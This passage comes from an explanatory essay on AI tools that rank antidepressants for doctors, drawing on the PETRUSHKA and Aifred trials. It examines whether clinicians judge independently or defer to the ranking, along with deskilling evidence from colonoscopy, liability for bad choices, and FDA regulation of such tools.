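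Hiding the drugs' names stops a doctor from choosing one out of habit. It also makes it harder for her to use what she knows about each drug, although an expert might guess some of the names from the predictions for 30 side effects that her screen showed. Her judgement therefore mattered most before the list appeared, when she decided which drugs were unsafe.

The trial's abstract doesn't report how often patients left with the top-ranked option. If they had picked at random among the three, the figure would have been about 33%. Even 90% would be hard to interpret, because the patients' preferences helped set the order.

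The tool had a large influence on prescribing. According to Psychiatric News, sertraline, citalopram and fluoxetine made up 76% of prescriptions in usual care. In the tool group, mirtazapine, escitalopram and vortioxetine made up 81%, which leaves at most 19% for the first three drugs. So the tool changed the drug for at least 57 in every 100 patients, allowing for sampling error.

Patients whose care included the tool were more likely to stay on their treatment, but that doesn't show that their doctors reasoned independently. The trial compared care with and without the tool, and it could have produced the same result whether every doctor discussed all three options carefully or told the patient to tap the top one. To test independence, researchers would have to compare what doctors do when the ranking is good with what they do when it is bad.

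### The Aifred trial

A smaller trial tested a tool from the Canadian company Aifred Health. *Artificial Intelligence in Depression–Medication Enhancement (AID-ME)* (Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues, 2025) describes software that predicts a patient's chance of remission on eight antidepressants and two combinations, and ranks these treatments by that chance. Clinicians could prescribe whatever they wanted. The researchers asked them only to log in at each visit.

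Depression went into remission in 12 of the 42 patients whose clinicians had the tool (29%) and in none of the 19 patients in the comparison group. The difference is statistically significant, but it depends heavily on there being no remissions in the comparison group. Benrimoh and colleagues would have expected about 10% of that group, or roughly two patients, to reach remission. If two had, the same test would have given a P value of about 0.19, which is quite compatible with chance. The trial stopped early because funding ran out, and many of its authors worked for Aifred or held shares in it.

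The trial included a count of how often clinicians opened the ranking, which hospitals should copy. About 67% opened it at the first treatment visit and 7% at the second, so some patients in the tool group may have received a drug from a clinician who never looked at the ranking. The software also included charts of the patient's symptoms and step-by-step advice from a national guideline, so the ranking may not have caused the improvement.

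The main article doesn't report how often clinicians prescribed the top option. The model tended to rank escitalopram first, so a clinician who usually prescribes escitalopram would often have prescribed the top option anyway.

The two trials also differed in whom they randomised. Benrimoh and colleagues randomised clinicians, so no clinician treated some patients with the tool and others without it. In the PETRUSHKA trial, the same doctor could have patients in both groups. A doctor who learned from the tool that vortioxetine suited certain patients might have started prescribing it in usual care too, and the trial would have underestimated the tool's effect.

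### The case against requiring independence

If patients do better when doctors follow a tool, a rule that makes doctors decide for themselves could harm patients. Funer and Wiesing argue that doctors have autonomy only because it serves patients. Under usual care in the PETRUSHKA trial, doctors gave 52% of patients the same drug, sertraline, which suggests that they often chose out of habit rather than independent judgement.

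Several studies suggest that doctors lose some of the benefit of a good tool when they depart from its advice. In Jacobs and colleagues' study, clinicians would have scored much higher if they had always chosen the tool's top antidepressant. In Everett and colleagues' study, physicians added little to what GPT-4 achieved alone. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, experts thought few of the clinicians' responses to red alerts were justified.

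Other recent studies compare doctors with and without AI, and most of their results favour using it. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) describes a randomised study of 101 American physicians who made management decisions that generalists often refer to specialists. They performed better with GPT-5.4, or with any tool they liked, than with conventional resources. Some physicians who had access to AI never used it, and the gap between users and non-users was larger than the gap between the randomised groups. The comparison of users with non-users is less reliable because physicians chose whether to use AI, and those who did may have differed in other ways.

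In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians wrote plans for 200 scenarios and then revised them after reading an AI's recommendations. Their adherence to guidelines rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. The quality rating rose for 51 plans and fell for six. The physicians often used some recommendations and left out others, so they were exercising judgement, but some of the advice they left out may have been sound.

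Overrides can help patients as well as harm them. Suppose a tool's top option is the best choice for 80 of 100 patients, and doctors override it for 20. If the tool is right for 12 of those 20 and the doctors for 5, the overrides leave seven more patients on a worse drug. If those numbers are reversed, seven more patients get the best drug. The tool is 80% accurate in both cases, so a hospital can't use overall accuracy to decide whether to discourage overrides. It needs to know how often each is right when doctors and the tool disagree.

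In the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, overriding the model helped. Physicians who saw one recommended treatment did far better than if they had always followed it, although the model had appeared to do better than doctors on past patients overall. The model's advantage shrank significantly when the plausible treatments varied widely or several of the patient's organ systems were abnormal, but not in the sickest patients. A hospital that told doctors to be careful only with very sick patients would therefore have warned them about the wrong cases.

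### What an average leaves out

The ten-point benefit in the PETRUSHKA trial is a net figure. The tool might have kept ten more patients per 100 on their drug and harmed nobody. Or it might have kept 20 on a drug they would otherwise have stopped, and led ten to stop one they would otherwise have kept taking. The trial can't show which happened. In the second case, a doctor who could recognise those ten patients in advance would improve on the tool.

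It is unclear how many doctors could do that. Psychiatric Times' *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (2026) reports that the tool's benefit came from primary care, where 16% of patients stopped their drug with the tool and 28% without it. The difference was not significant among psychiatrists' patients, and the researchers and an accompanying editorial suggest that psychiatrists' experience makes the tool less useful to them. That may be right, but subtracting the primary care patients from the totals leaves only 33 in psychiatric care, of whom five of 15 stopped with the tool and three of 18 without it. That is too few patients to show much about whether psychiatrists choose better than the software.

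A doctor has a stronger case for departing from the ranking when she has information that the ranking doesn't reflect. As Ostinelli and colleagues describe PETRUSHKA, a patient's other illnesses change its prediction for fluoxetine, the drug it uses as a baseline, but not its estimates of how the other drugs compare with fluoxetine. Heart disease would therefore do little to reorder the list, and the doctor has to exclude drugs that are dangerous for the heart.

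The list may also omit suitable treatments. Aifred's model lacked the data to score vortioxetine, or mirtazapine on its own, although its software still displayed them. Those two drugs made up 53% of prescriptions in PETRUSHKA's group. Two tools for the same illness, each with a favourable trial, could therefore have led to different prescriptions for many of the same patients.

PETRUSHKA handles patients' values better than most ranking tools, but side effects always count for a third of the score. Patients can't change that share, whether they would put up with anything to recover or fear side effects above all. The tool also leaves out emotional blunting, a side effect that matters to many patients. A doctor could learn about either concern by asking a couple of questions. In HCPLive's *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Persistence in MDD, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD* (2026), Cipriani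 says the tool is much better than the judgement of doctors without psychiatric expertise. But he warns against trusting any such tool automatically, because it may predict less well for people unlike those in its data.

### The same mistake in every hospital

Doctors who choose treatments independently make different mistakes from one another. One prescribes too much of drug A, another forgets drug B, and colleagues whose patients are doing better may notice. If every hospital uses the same tool, a flaw in it affects the same kind of patient everywhere, and no doctor's results stand out.

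Suppose 1,000 doctors each choose badly for 5% of patients, and a tool would choose badly for 3%. If the doctors all follow the tool, they make two fewer bad choices per 100 patients. But if nearly all of that 3% are patients over 75, that group might do worse than before, and it could take years to discover why.

This is a good reason to preserve some independent choices, but not every doctor has to make one for every patient. Having doctors choose without the ranking in a few clinics, or for a random sample of patients, could reveal the problem. The argument also applies to doctors' existing prescribing habits. When half of patients get sertraline, doctors may well be repeating one another's mistakes. PETRUSHKA's prescriptions were spread more evenly across drugs than the doctors' were.

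### Do skills fade?

A doctor who follows a tool for years may become worse at choosing without it. The best direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible polyps on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced Polish doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI.

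| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish figures are the share of procedures in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. The Norwegian figures are the share in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the levels aren't comparable between countries.

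The Polish decline is worrying, but the study compared two three-month periods without randomising anyone, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of it. In Norway, neither the experienced nor the inexperienced doctors did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed. The experienced doctors' results are still compatible with a modest loss of skill, so the two studies don't flatly contradict each other. The evidence on inexperienced doctors is thinner, since three of the seven performed 25 or fewer procedures in the final phase.

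Spotting a polyp is also different from choosing a drug. A doctor who relies on a ranking might forget, or never learn, why one antidepressant suits a patient with insomnia, but she might also learn about drugs she had never thought to prescribe. Neither study can show which is more likely. If skills do fade, regular practice without the ranking would be a more direct remedy than asking doctors to second-guess it in every consultation.

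### Who answers for the choice?

A doctor could be blamed for harm to a patient whether or not she followed the tool. In the invented diabetes example, suppose she orders drug A because the tool ranks it first, and overlooks an allergy in the notes. The patient's lawyer will argue that a careful doctor would have checked. Now suppose she chooses drug C, the patient does badly, and a trial has shown that patients do better on the tool's choices. The lawyer will argue that she ignored proven advice, and that argument gets stronger as the evidence for the tool improves.

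Following the tool may feel less risky to the clinician than overriding it. If she follows it, she can point out that the hospital bought it and that her colleagues would have done the same, but if she overrides it, the decision is on record as hers alone. Fear of liability could therefore push her towards the top option even when she has a good reason to reject it, making the recommendation one of Funer and Wiesing's "quasi-commands".

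Vaidya reports that provider groups asked the FDA in October 2026 to hold developers responsible for generative AI devices. The groups have a point, because a doctor can't find a badly estimated weight in a model. Promising that she will catch the model's mistakes moves the risk to her, even though she can't control it.

But the FDA mainly decides what makers have to show about their products. Courts usually decide who compensates an injured patient, so stricter rules from the agency wouldn't necessarily protect a doctor from a lawsuit. The request also concerns devices, so a ranking tool that counts as non-device CDS would fall outside it, even though that exclusion depends on the doctor being able to review the recommendation.

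If developers were liable for every bad outcome, they would have a reason to discourage doctors from overriding the system's ranking, even when the doctors are right. It seems fairer to divide responsibility according to what each party can control. The developer would answer for a bad ranking based on correct data, the hospital for wrong data or appointments too short for a proper check, and the doctor for what she knew or should have asked, such as whether the patient has an allergy. The doctor's independence would then matter for liability, but only for her part of the decision.

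### Regulating a directive tool openly

A maker could also stop claiming that its tool only supports the doctor's judgement. It would tell doctors to order the top option unless they find a specific reason not to, accept regulation as a device, and prove that patients treated this way do at least as well as others. The doctor would check the data, exclude unsafe drugs and ask what the patient wants. PETRUSHKA already divides the work in a fairly similar way, and the University of Oxford's *Digital tool that personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes* reports that it takes three minutes.

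Admitting that the software directs treatment would be more honest than asking a doctor to sign for a judgement she hasn't made. It would also direct the maker's effort towards patients' health, which matters more to patients than how their doctor reached a decision. A patient could learn that software chose her drug, how well the software performs and when her doctor would overrule it.

Proving that patients do better takes a lot of time and money, though. The PETRUSHKA project began in October 2018, according to ISRCTN, and published its main results more than seven years later. Aifred's trial ran out of money and had 61 patients to analyse. Updates make this harder. If a new version reduced the share of patients who stop their drug from 27% to 24%, a trial would need about 3,300 patients in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference. Few makers could repeat that for every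 update, so they might leave an outdated model in use or never build the tool. Either outcome would also harm patients. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay access to useful tools and discourage investment.

The FDA is considering ways to reduce the cost for devices built on generative AI. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the agency might accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. The FDA has also suggested assessing these devices somewhat as medicine assesses doctors, who aren't tested on every case they might meet. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes this "competency assessment" as benchmark tests outside the clinic followed by confirmation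 in clinical settings. According to a separate Mondaq analysis, the approach would almost certainly require Congress to change the law.

One weakness of the comparison with doctors is that software can repeat a mistake across far more patients. A newly qualified doctor with a gap in her knowledge sees perhaps 20 patients a day and has senior colleagues nearby, but software with the same gap could advise thousands in a morning. Monitoring would have to find such gaps quickly, by comparing how patients fare on the tool's choices with how they fare on choices made without it. If every doctor orders the top option, that comparison is impossible. So even a maker that openly directs treatment would need some doctors to keep choosing without the list.
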